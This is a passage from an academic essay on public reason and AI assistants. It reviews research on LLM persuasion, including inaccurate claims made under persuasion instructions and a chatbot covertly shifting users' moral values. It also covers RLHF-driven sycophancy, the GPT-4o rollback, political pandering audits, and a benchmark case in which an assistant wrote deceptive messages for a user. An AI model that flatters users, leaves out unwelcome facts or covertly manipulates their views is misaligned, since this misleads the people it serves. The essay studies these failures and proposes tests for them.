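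The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it (P = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (2026) published in September, Salvi and colleagues attributed this figure to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. The estimated 49 per cent gain in the odds has a confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent, so the results are compatible with either a large benefit from personal information or none.

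Larger trials point to a small benefit or none. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to try to change Americans' minds about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Every method moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no gain from demographic tailoring, though they warn that they tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

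| Trial | People | What the persuader knew about them | What the knowledge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Five demographic facts and their party | 49 per cent higher odds of agreement, not statistically significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Information from the start of the survey | No clear gain, though the design could detect 2 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Their opinion and their reasons for it; in later studies also demographics and politics | 0.4 points |

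Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves the most weight, partly because of its size and partly because the personalised models in their first study saw each person's own explanation of their opinion. If someone wrote that she opposed the safety net because families should help their own members first, a model could answer that objection, which comes close to arguing from her stated values. Yet the average gain across all their methods was less than half a point, and no method gained more than one point.

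Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, including one to connect the position to the listener's core moral values. Models with this instruction were significantly less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Feinberg and Willer's finding could still hold, because they compared articles that they had written around different values. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model told to concentrate on values with one free to use any argument, including an appeal to values when that looked promising. Many of their models also had to work out the listener's values during the chat. The result is a good reason to doubt that reframing is the best strategy for a chatbot, but it leaves open whether a well-chosen appeal to values is more persuasive than a badly chosen one.

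*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* is more favourable to matching. In one of its experiments, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and the fairness and loyalty messages accounted for most of the effect. They were also willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used matching messages. A person one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician with a liberal message. But the experiment measured what people thought of the messages, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can think better of a message without changing their minds about the policy.

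### Arguments from a doctrine

None of these trials had a model argue from Catholic teaching to Catholics, from Islamic law to Muslims or from Nozick to libertarians. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with religious messages written by people. Political scientists have run dozens since 2010, and a recent reanalysis of the original data combined 58 estimates of the messages' effect on political attitudes.

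On average, a religious message moved opinion by about 1 point out of 100 compared with no message or an unrelated one, which is within the range of chance. Fourteen of the estimates compared a religious message with a secular one of similar content, for instance a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity. The religious version's average advantage was also about 1 point and within the range of chance. Endorsements of a policy by religious leaders had no larger effect. Surprisingly, members of the religion in question responded no more strongly than other people, and devout members no more strongly than less devout ones. A few experiments, in Egypt, Nigeria and India, did find effects of 8 to 11 points, so religious messages may be powerful in some places or on some subjects.

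These experiments suggest that quoting scripture does not reliably persuade believers. But most participants read or heard a fixed message, and the researchers usually knew nothing more about their beliefs than that they were Christian or Muslim. An assistant could ask a Catholic how much authority she gives to papal teaching, then take her through the arguments on both sides. We cannot infer from the average effect of a sermon how persuasive such a conversation would be.

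A small effect would not count against the convergence view either, since a passage from Isaiah may justify the safety net to a Christian whether or not it changes her mind. But the experiments do weaken the fear that an assistant that knows someone's religion can use it to reliably sway her vote.

### The price in accuracy

The most effective of the eight instructions to the models was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. A Catholic and a libertarian can also check factual claims by common standards, so the most persuasive material in these trials was closer to the consensus theorist's accessible reasons than to private doctrine. Values are still necessary, because the number of families a bill would lift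 out of poverty is a reason to support it only for someone who cares about poverty, though nearly everyone does to some degree.

Many of the claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, a conversation moved people by 15.9 points and contained about 22 claims, of which six or seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

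The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both this study and the election study, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A plausible explanation for the errors is that a model told to produce twenty facts runs out of good ones. If so, a developer could perhaps remove most of the errors without making the model much less persuasive. The models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may have quite different error rates.

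However, telling a model to be honest may not be enough. In a commentary on the election study, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when models are explicitly instructed to remain truthful. Training for persuasion can also reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had some open models draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The procedure selected replies only for predicted persuasiveness, without regard to errors, much like the website owner's software in Klenk's example of manipulation.

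So a shift in opinion is poor evidence that someone has gained a good reason. Under moderate idealisation, we would remove the claims that an easy search refutes and check whether the rest still give the person sufficient reason to accept the law. Suppose a libertarian comes to support the safety net after hearing 22 claims, seven of them false. The other 15 may give him sufficient reason, or his change of mind may have depended on the seven. We can't tell which from a rating between 0 and 100. True claims can mislead too if they all favour one side. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, and an instruction to persuade does not require a model to provide that information.

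Candour may also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. A sponsor who admits to having chosen the conclusion may likewise be less persuasive, and so has a motive not to disclose it.

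An experiment on moral judgement suggests a deeper problem for any view that starts from a person's own values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated an immoral act and then discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach but had instructions to covertly push lenient ratings up and severe ones down. According to the paper's title, the changes lasted. Someone could use the same method to change a user's values and then argue accurately from her new ones. Open justification would treat these values like any others unless it took some account of how she came by them.

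### DeliberationBench

If persuasion is not a sign of good reasons, researchers need another way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views on some proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people who change their minds in such a poll mostly do so because of information and argument. A model that moves people in the same direction as the poll is therefore less worrying than one that moves them the opposite way.

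The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The topics included taxes, benefits, voting systems, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals, while a control group chatted about travel. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

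Across proposals, the average change after the chats was positively correlated with the average change in the original poll, both for the general political proposals (P = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (P = 0.01). There was no such correlation in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although people enjoyed some much more than others.

Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls on general political subjects, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 on a 0-to-10 scale, while after the chats it was practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

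In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that developers should not train models to match the benchmark's deliberative polls, because a model could move people in the same direction as the polls with faulty or one-sided arguments. They want the benchmark used alongside other tests, including tests of whether users end up believing true things. Deliberative polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also acknowledge that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people from other traditions may not share its idea of good influence.

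The benchmark suits an assistant that discusses a policy in general terms, but it fits arguments from private doctrines less well. Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and answers to people who disagree, which is close to the consensus theorist's picture of citizens reasoning together. The benchmark also uses averages. If half the users are Catholics and half are libertarians, an assistant that accurately explains what each outlook implies for the safety net might move the Catholics up by one point on the ten-point scale and the libertarians down by one. The average would stay the same while the spread of opinion grew. If a deliberative poll had moved the same people up by half a point on average, the assistant would seem to differ from the benchmark, even though it had misled nobody and a convergence theorist would not object to the result.

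Comparing groups separately could show differences that averages hide. Hewitt and colleagues compared political parties and people with different initial opinions, and the correlation held up, but they did not divide people by religion or philosophy. A closer test for a Catholic user would be a deliberative poll among Catholics, with briefings on both solidarity and subsidiarity and Catholic experts who disagree about the bill. If an assistant's Catholic arguments moved users in much the same direction as the poll's discussions did, the assistant would be less likely to have left out the part of the tradition that did not suit its conclusion. Someone would have to choose the experts, though, and Catholics would disagree about who qualifies.

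## When does answering in the user's terms become pandering?

Suppose a libertarian asks an assistant whether Nozick's principles rule out the safety net, and makes clear that he hopes they do. Much of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* supports him. But Nozick also held that past injustices in how people acquired property need correcting, and he allowed that this might require a more extensive state for a time. An assistant that reasons from Nozick will mention this because it bears on the question, while one that panders will leave it out because the user would rather not hear it. Both may quote the same book and reach the same conclusion, so we often can't tell from a single answer whether an assistant is pandering.

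An assistant that argues in a user's own terms is pandering if it fits its answer to his hopes rather than his premises. Changing the hopes and the premises one at a time shows the difference. Suppose a second libertarian asks the same question, hoping that Nozick permits the safety net. He should get the same account of Nozick as the first man did. If the second user followed Hayek, though, the answer should change, whatever he hoped to hear.

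Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy. It would count against an assistant that correctly told a Catholic that her Church opposes assisted dying, if she was glad to hear it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Its grading scheme has a separate label for claims based on faith or values, so it does not treat belief in the Resurrection as a factual error.

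### How approval becomes agreement

Developers usually train an assistant partly on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters like agreement a little more than correction, the reward model will score agreement a little higher.

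An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), examined data that Anthropic had used for training and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training therefore rewarded agreement as well as truthfulness, and the two conflicted whenever the user was wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the incentive to agree wins. In their idealised account, training reweights the model's possible answers as follows:

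> π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x before this stage of training, r is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Training makes the model agree with a user's false belief more often exactly when the weight e^(βr) is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point higher because raters mildly prefer them. Training raises agreement to 54 per cent with β = 1 and to 76 per cent with β = 2.

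Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than answers that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The questions were not political, but the mechanism doesn't depend on political bias. Raters who favour agreement with whoever is speaking will teach a model to agree with both opponents and supporters of abortion.

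Newer evidence suggests that human raters deserve less of the blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three data sets of human comparisons and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. The data sets differed most on mistaken claims about moral and personal matters. There, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while raters recruited from five countries for a data set on diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points.

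Developers also use models as judges, and the judges' written criteria can reward agreement by accident. When the researchers asked Claude for criteria that would promote social harmony, the result favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They picked 20 such values as likely to cause sycophancy and trained a small model on criteria for them. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than when it was trained on criteria for the opposite values.

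### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI started releasing on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model's memory of the user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

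OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It said it would test for sycophancy in future and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

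This is the company's own account, and it doesn't report how much sycophancy increased or whether political answers changed. But it shows why a developer cannot detect pandering by asking whether users are satisfied. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised more personalisation so that users could control how ChatGPT behaved. Later measurements suggest that personalisation can increase sycophancy.

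### What models do when they know the user's politics

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions and varied only how the person asking introduced himself. When he gave no introduction, the models' answers to 500 questions that divide Americans by party were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70 to 77 per cent of the time. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when he said he was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when he said he was a progressive Democrat. The models may have been accommodating someone even without an introduction, since they picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time when asked what the unidentified person wanted to hear.

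The person had asked for the model's own view, so these shifts were not arguments from his premises. But the prompt's wording may exaggerate the shifts, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated who the user is from what the user says. They gave 13 models short news items containing evidence for both sides of a policy question, sometimes with a description of the user's political type, sometimes with the user's opinion, and sometimes with both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, judged the answers. The share that left out one side's facts or arguments was as follows:

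| What the model knew about the user | Answers that left out one side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 per cent |
| Political type | 20 per cent |
| Opinion | 28 per cent |
| Both | 39 per cent |

These omissions are the same fault as leaving out Nozick's views on past injustice, and a user who doesn't know what is missing will find them hard to notice.

Some models responded more to the description of a user's politics than to the views he expressed. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. These answers neither agreed with what he had said nor reasoned from it. The exact size of the shift is uncertain, because the judges' scores agreed less closely when the model had both the description and the user's argument. The prompt also invited some tailoring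 by stating that the model was writing for a user with the background described.

Timoneda used a more natural set-up, in which scripted users revealed their views over several turns of small talk. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to take a position in about three quarters of its answers when the user asked directly whether abortion should be legal, but it had already leaned towards the user's side in its replies to the small talk. All six systems also took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on some political questions reflects how their developers handle politics rather than an inability to adapt.

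Models do something similar with private moral disputes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgements of personal conflicts with their answers to the person involved. All seven were more agreeable or more non-committal when addressing that person.

An assistant must know a user's religion to argue from it, and that knowledge may make pandering more likely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before messages designed to tempt 14 models into agreeing. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, whereas a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model can know a good deal about a user without agreeing inappropriately much more often. Without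 any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

### Does sycophancy change what people think?

Sycophantic advice can bring people who lean in opposite directions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as sharing money, forecasting the stock market or judging a public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used the chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected them to move further apart.

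A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people's views closer together by less, but it didn't push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that remain. They also summarise an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarised political issues, in which standard models didn't change attitudes, but models told to be sycophantic or the reverse sometimes did.

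These results make it less likely that ordinary sycophancy is rapidly polarising people. They are less informative about arguments from a doctrine, because a Catholic and a libertarian who each come to understand their own tradition better may legitimately end up further apart, and a user can form a mistaken view of her Church without changing her mind about the bill.

The evidence on what users want is mixed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which chatbots validated people's opinions almost 50 per cent more than humans did, and users trusted and preferred the sycophantic ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if people like some validation but dislike getting more of it than they are used to.

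Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most, and preferred answers from their own side to answers from the other. Its author, who discloses consulting income from Meta, wants users to choose a political perspective from a menu instead of having a model guess one. This would avoid wrong guesses and let users know which perspective they were getting. It would not by itself prevent pandering, since an answer labelled "libertarian" can still leave out what Nozick wrote about past injustice.

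### Taking people as they are

Convergence theorists faced a version of this problem before chatbots existed. The simplest way to decide which reasons a person has is to accept all her beliefs as they stand. Eberle called this "justificatory populism". In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes it as taking people's outlooks "irrespective of their epistemic pockmarks and doxastic defects", that is, however badly they have reasoned and whatever false beliefs they hold. Moderate idealisation, which corrects only the obvious mistakes, was meant to avoid this.

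A pandering assistant is populist in Eberle's sense, because it treats the user's present opinion as settled and looks for ways to support it. In one respect it is worse than a consistent populist, who would count everything the libertarian believes, including any belief that past injustices need putting right. The assistant uses only the beliefs that support the conclusion he wants. Another of his beliefs may therefore defeat its argument, which would then fail to give him a sufficient reason even by the populist's undemanding standard.

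An assistant can also correct too much. Suppose an observant Jew asks for help with a letter opposing the bill that would require slaughterhouses to stun every animal. The assistant decides that a better-informed Jew would interpret the religious law less strictly, so it drafts a letter that accepts the bill with minor changes. It has substituted its judgement for hers in a letter written in her name. Wolterstorff's complaint about idealisation applies here, because she has no obvious reason to care what an improved version of herself would think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that David Enoch has raised a similar objection and that Gaus replied to it.

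An assistant can answer this objection more easily than a theorist of legitimate law can. A theorist who asks whether a law is justified to millions of people has to imagine what they would believe if their mistakes were corrected, because she can't talk to them all. An assistant is already talking to the user. If the user has missed the bill's exemption for religious slaughter, the assistant can point it out and let her decide whether she still objects. She can also reject the correction if the assistant has misunderstood her.

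How far the assistant should go in correcting the user depends on the kind of claim she makes. It should correct a wrong figure in the bill but leave her belief in the authority of the Torah alone. Her reading of her own tradition falls in between. If she says it includes a rule that no authority has taught, the assistant should tell her so. If she follows a minority of respected rabbis, it should tell her that most disagree and still help her argue the minority's case. Even then, the assistant could steer her by choosing which errors to mention, for instance by correcting only those that helped the bill's opponents.

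### Tests for pandering

These distinctions suggest experiments that change one feature of a conversation and keep the rest the same.

| Change | Keep the same | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion the user hopes for | The doctrine and the question | The assistant cites different parts of the doctrine |
| The side the user takes in a dispute within the tradition | The doctrine and the question | It mentions the dispute only when that helps the user |
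| The user's politics or religion | A factual question | It changes, softens or withholds the facts |
| The doctrine | The conclusion the user hopes for | It finds support for that conclusion in every doctrine |

For the first test, a researcher should choose cases unwelcome to different political camps. Catholic teaching, for example, now rejects both assisted suicide and the death penalty. The researcher could invent one Catholic user who hopes her Church permits assisted suicide and another who hopes it permits the death penalty. A model that merely leaned left or right would probably do worse with one user than the other, while a model that pandered would do badly with both.

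*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) ran a similar test on personal conduct rather than politics. The 140 dilemmas drew on a classical Islamic collection about virtue, and each came with the relevant verses and sayings of Muhammad. A user described the dilemma, received advice and then pushed back. All eight systems gave worse advice on average after the pushback. On a scale from −1 to +1, scores fell by as much as 0.60 when the user insisted or made a personal appeal, such as "if you cared about me you'd help". When the user cited a false religious authority, the stronger systems usually checked the claim and improved their advice.

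In one dilemma, a user wanted to reconcile two estranged relatives by falsely telling each that the other had said affectionate things. Ansari, a specialised Islamic assistant, found a real teaching that permits some well-meant untruths for the sake of peace. It told the user that the plan was highly praised and wrote the invented messages. Kadous and Olsen judged that it had misapplied the teaching. Checking that the source existed would not have caught this error, so a test for pandering has to examine how an assistant applies a text as well as whether it quotes the text correctly. Adding one instruction to remain steadfast raised Ansari's score after pushback from 0.48 to 0.84.

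The benchmark can also count respect for a user's wishes as weakness. In one form of pushback, the user asks the assistant to "skip the religious stuff", and an assistant that complies may just be letting her choose the kind of advice she wants. The benchmark draws on a collection that Muslims of different schools accept, which keeps most scholarly disputes out of the test.

Published work comes less close to the second test. *Sacred or Synthetic?*, the study of rulings from the four Sunni schools, prompted models to give one school's ruling and mention any disagreement within that school. A test for pandering would add users who had already taken a side and check whether the assistant reported the disagreement as readily to those on the winning side as to those on the losing side.

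Timoneda's third test asked about climate change, on a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus. Four of the six systems gave almost identical answers to strong sceptics and people who strongly accepted the evidence. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 with no information about the user but 6.8 with strong sceptics, and it sided outright with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. Gemma 4 took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics, though it usually kept to the consensus when it did. A researcher who checked only the accuracy of the stated facts would miss most of Gemma's accommodation.

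Fu and colleagues' experiment is a partial version of the fourth test, since it varied the user's identity and opinion separately. But its identities were American political types, and nobody can deduce a position on a tax from "Faith and Flag Conservative" as they might from utilitarianism. A user's phrasing can also reveal what he hopes to hear. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a way to test this by varying contested terms and slanted premises as well as the user's biography.

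All of these tests need to count refusals. Gemma 4 declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion, so it could not be accused of siding with anyone there. But a Catholic who asks it what her Church's teaching implies for an abortion law needs an answer, and the tests should record whether she gets one.

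## What is lost if each user hears different reasons?

An assistant could pass all these tests with every user and still change how a society argues. Suppose a million Catholics and a million libertarians ask a chatbot about the safety-net bill. Without deceiving or flattering anyone, it accurately gives the Catholics an argument from solidarity and the libertarians one from Nozick. Neither group hears the other's argument or knows what the chatbot told the other. Consensus theorists think that citizens who get their reasons this way lose something that unites them and a way of knowing whether they can trust one another.

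### Shared reasons as a civic bond

Gaus, Jeffrey Stout and others have argued that citizens need only converge on the same principles of justice, and that also seeking a common justification serves no practical purpose. Stephen Macedo (2010), in *Why Public Reason?*, defends seeking a common justification. Neufeld (2022), in *Public Reason and Political Autonomy*, holds that citizens who share political autonomy by settling fundamental questions with public reasons form "a civic people". He thinks they avoid alienation and domination, and can be civic friends.

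In *Convergence in the Political Liberal Community*, Van Schoelandt (2019) describes and criticises a similar ideal of community defended by Andrew Lister, R. J. Leland and Han van Wietmarschen. They think citizens form a community when each is committed to using only shared values in political argument. Leland and van Wietmarschen add that citizens must care about one another's interests without imposing their own idea of the good or deferring to one they reject. In Van Schoelandt's example, Alf admires thinness and Betty thinks that big is beautiful. Alf would impose his ideal on Betty by giving her a gym membership for her birthday, and would defer to hers by giving her doughnuts that he thinks are bad for her. He can avoid both by choosing a present based on values they share, and citizens can do the same by choosing laws based on freedom, equality and security.

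Van Schoelandt replies that shared values are not enough. In one example, Alf buys Betty a fashionable fur coat because they both like fashion. She finds it repulsive because she objects to fur on moral grounds. Alf chose badly because he relied only on a value they share and ignored the rest of her outlook. Citizens who care about each other therefore have to ask whether a law is acceptable to others all things considered. They can only find out if people are free to voice their objections, including religious ones.

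Van Schoelandt also suggests that a community may not need shared reasons at all. In an episode of the television comedy *Parks and Recreation*, the unsociable Ron dreads the big birthday party he thinks Leslie has planned, but she instead gives him a room where he can eat a steak and watch war films alone. Leslie might think *The Dirty Dozen* is a good choice because it is a classic, while Ron likes it because it is a war film. She is a good friend because she paid attention to what he would enjoy.

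Billingham defends convergence more modestly, by pointing out that it permits common reasoning too. Citizens may still argue from equality or the general welfare, but a law's legitimacy does not depend on their doing so. This is a good defence of the theory, but in practice people may have less reason to look for common arguments if a chatbot gives each of them a ready one in their own terms.

Van Schoelandt's kind of community could suffer as well. A pacifist who explains her objection to conscription only to a chatbot has not explained it to the citizens who are about to vote for conscription. Similarly, a shopping website might recommend the same evening to Ron without anyone becoming his friend.

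### Why citizens need assurance

Shared reasons may also help citizens trust one another. Hédoin (2023), in *In Search of a Stable Consensus*, explains the problem, drawing on Weithman's interpretation of Rawls. People with a sense of justice want to do their part if others do theirs, but they do not want to be taken advantage of. A religious party might respect religious freedom while it holds power, as long as it expects its secular rivals to do so when they win. Hédoin represents the choice as an "assurance game", in which the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

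| | Bob acts justly | Bob acts unjustly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann acts justly** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann acts unjustly** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob both do best if both act justly. But with these payoffs, Ann should act justly only if she thinks Bob is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Bob is in the same position, so Ann also has to consider what he expects of her, what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Weithman interprets public reason as the solution to this problem. When officials defend their proposals with shared political values, they show one another that they are committed to a just constitution and are not waiting for a chance to impose their own doctrines.

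Common standards may also let citizens check one another. Gillian Hadfield and Macedo base this argument on a model of a market in which buyers boycott dishonest sellers. The boycott works only if the buyers agree on what counts as cheating and know that they agree. Similarly, citizens whose government postpones an election can resist together only if they agree that it has broken the rules.

A convergence theorist can reply that citizens need a common rule but not common reasons for it. If the constitution fixes the election date, a Catholic and a libertarian can both see that the government has missed it, whatever their reasons for valuing elections. That reply is weaker if the constitution allows postponement in an "emergency", because people often interpret a vague rule by asking what it is for.

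Critics also object that public reason is "cheap talk". An official who plans to impose his religion can praise freedom and equality as easily as anyone else, and has good reason to if it wins his rivals' cooperation. Kogelmann adds in *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* that public reason often leaves a question open, so people can argue for whatever policy suits their private interests. John Thrasher and Vallier worry that citizens will mistake an occasional lapse for bad faith and respond in kind, until hardly anyone acts justly.

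Hédoin tries to rescue Rawls's solution. In this version, the members of a political community all observe an official giving public reasons, and all infer from this that everyone will act justly. If they also know that they reason alike, each can rely on the others. Hédoin admits that this solution is fragile when some people are unreasonable.

Assurance also depends on an event that everyone can observe, and a private chat is not one. Even if an assistant gave every user the same public reasons, this would provide little assurance unless users knew that the others had heard them too. The privacy of these conversations may therefore damage mutual trust as much as the variety of reasons does.

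### Effort as a sign of good faith

If public reason fails because it takes no effort, speech that takes more effort might succeed. *When Public Reason Fails Us* (Kogelmann and Stich 2016) argues that people can signal their commitment to justice by making the effort to speak in terms of other people's doctrines. A Christian official who wants to persuade a Hindu colleague on Hindu grounds must first learn a good deal about Hinduism. If she does, her colleague has some evidence that she wants to cooperate with him. Kogelmann and Stich compare such speech to a "blood oath". They also conclude that diversity helps a society solve the assurance problem, because good faith is harder to fake when there are more doctrines to learn.

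Hertzberg (2018), in *Convergence's Democracy Problem*, objects that voters influence their representatives, so nobody knows how much effort a representative put into finding reasons that appeal to a colleague. For example, a representative who quotes the Qur'an may have studied it for months to win over a Muslim colleague, or her Muslim constituents may have sent her the passage. If her colleagues cannot tell which happened, they cannot treat her speech as proof of commitment.

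*Public Reason as an Identifiable Signal*, which defends the consensus view, suggests that public reason can signal commitment because some beliefs are hard to leave out of a political argument. If Alf is a Catholic who believes that God forbids abortion, Betty can take his leaving that belief out as a sign of commitment. But she cannot easily see how hard he finds it, and a cunning fanatic could show the same restraint. The paper also argues that a signal can work without being hard to send, citing research by Martin Tanis and Tom Postmes in which people based their trust on whether others belonged to the same group. Public reason might then work as a sign of group membership, although fanatics could imitate that too.

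Chung (2019), in *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, tests both kinds of speech in a formal model. Two officials must agree on a constitutional change. One is sincere, and the other may be sincere or may secretly want to impose his own doctrine. The sincere official values a just settlement at J, imposing her own doctrine at 1, deadlock at 0 and subjugation at −S, where S is greater than J and J is greater than 1. She will refuse to cooperate if the probability that her colleague is insincere is above

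> (J − 1) / (J + S − 1).

This threshold is always below one half. It is one third when J = 25 and S = 48, for instance. Once the probability exceeds the threshold, public reason cannot restore cooperation, because sincere and insincere officials say the same things.

Chung then supposes that the society has N doctrines and that learning each one takes one unit of effort. The sincere official cooperates only if her colleague has learned hers. An insincere colleague who would value getting his way at H gains, on average, H/N for each unit of effort he spends. If H is greater than N, he learns every doctrine and nobody can distinguish him from a sincere official. If H is less than N, he learns none, and the signal can work.

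Even then, nothing guarantees that it will. The model also allows outcomes in which nobody makes the effort because nobody expects it to be rewarded, and the constitutional order breaks down. Diversity helps in one way, because deception takes more effort when N is larger. But diversity may also bring in fundamentalists who care so much about imposing their doctrine that they will make that effort.

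### If a machine does the learning

Kogelmann and Stich wrote before chatbots could explain Hinduism to anyone who asked, and Chung's model does not include them. But the model supports an inference about what such chatbots would do to the signal. Suppose that an AI system reduces the cost of learning each doctrine from one unit to c. An insincere official will then learn them all whenever

> H > cN.

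If learning each of 20 doctrines takes one unit of effort, an official who values getting his way at 15 units will not spend the 20 needed to pass as sincere. If each doctrine takes only half a unit, he needs 10 and will go ahead. As the effort per doctrine, c, approaches zero, almost any ambition makes deception worthwhile, and even a hundred more doctrines would hardly deter him. Fluency in other people's doctrines then becomes cheap talk, just like public reason.

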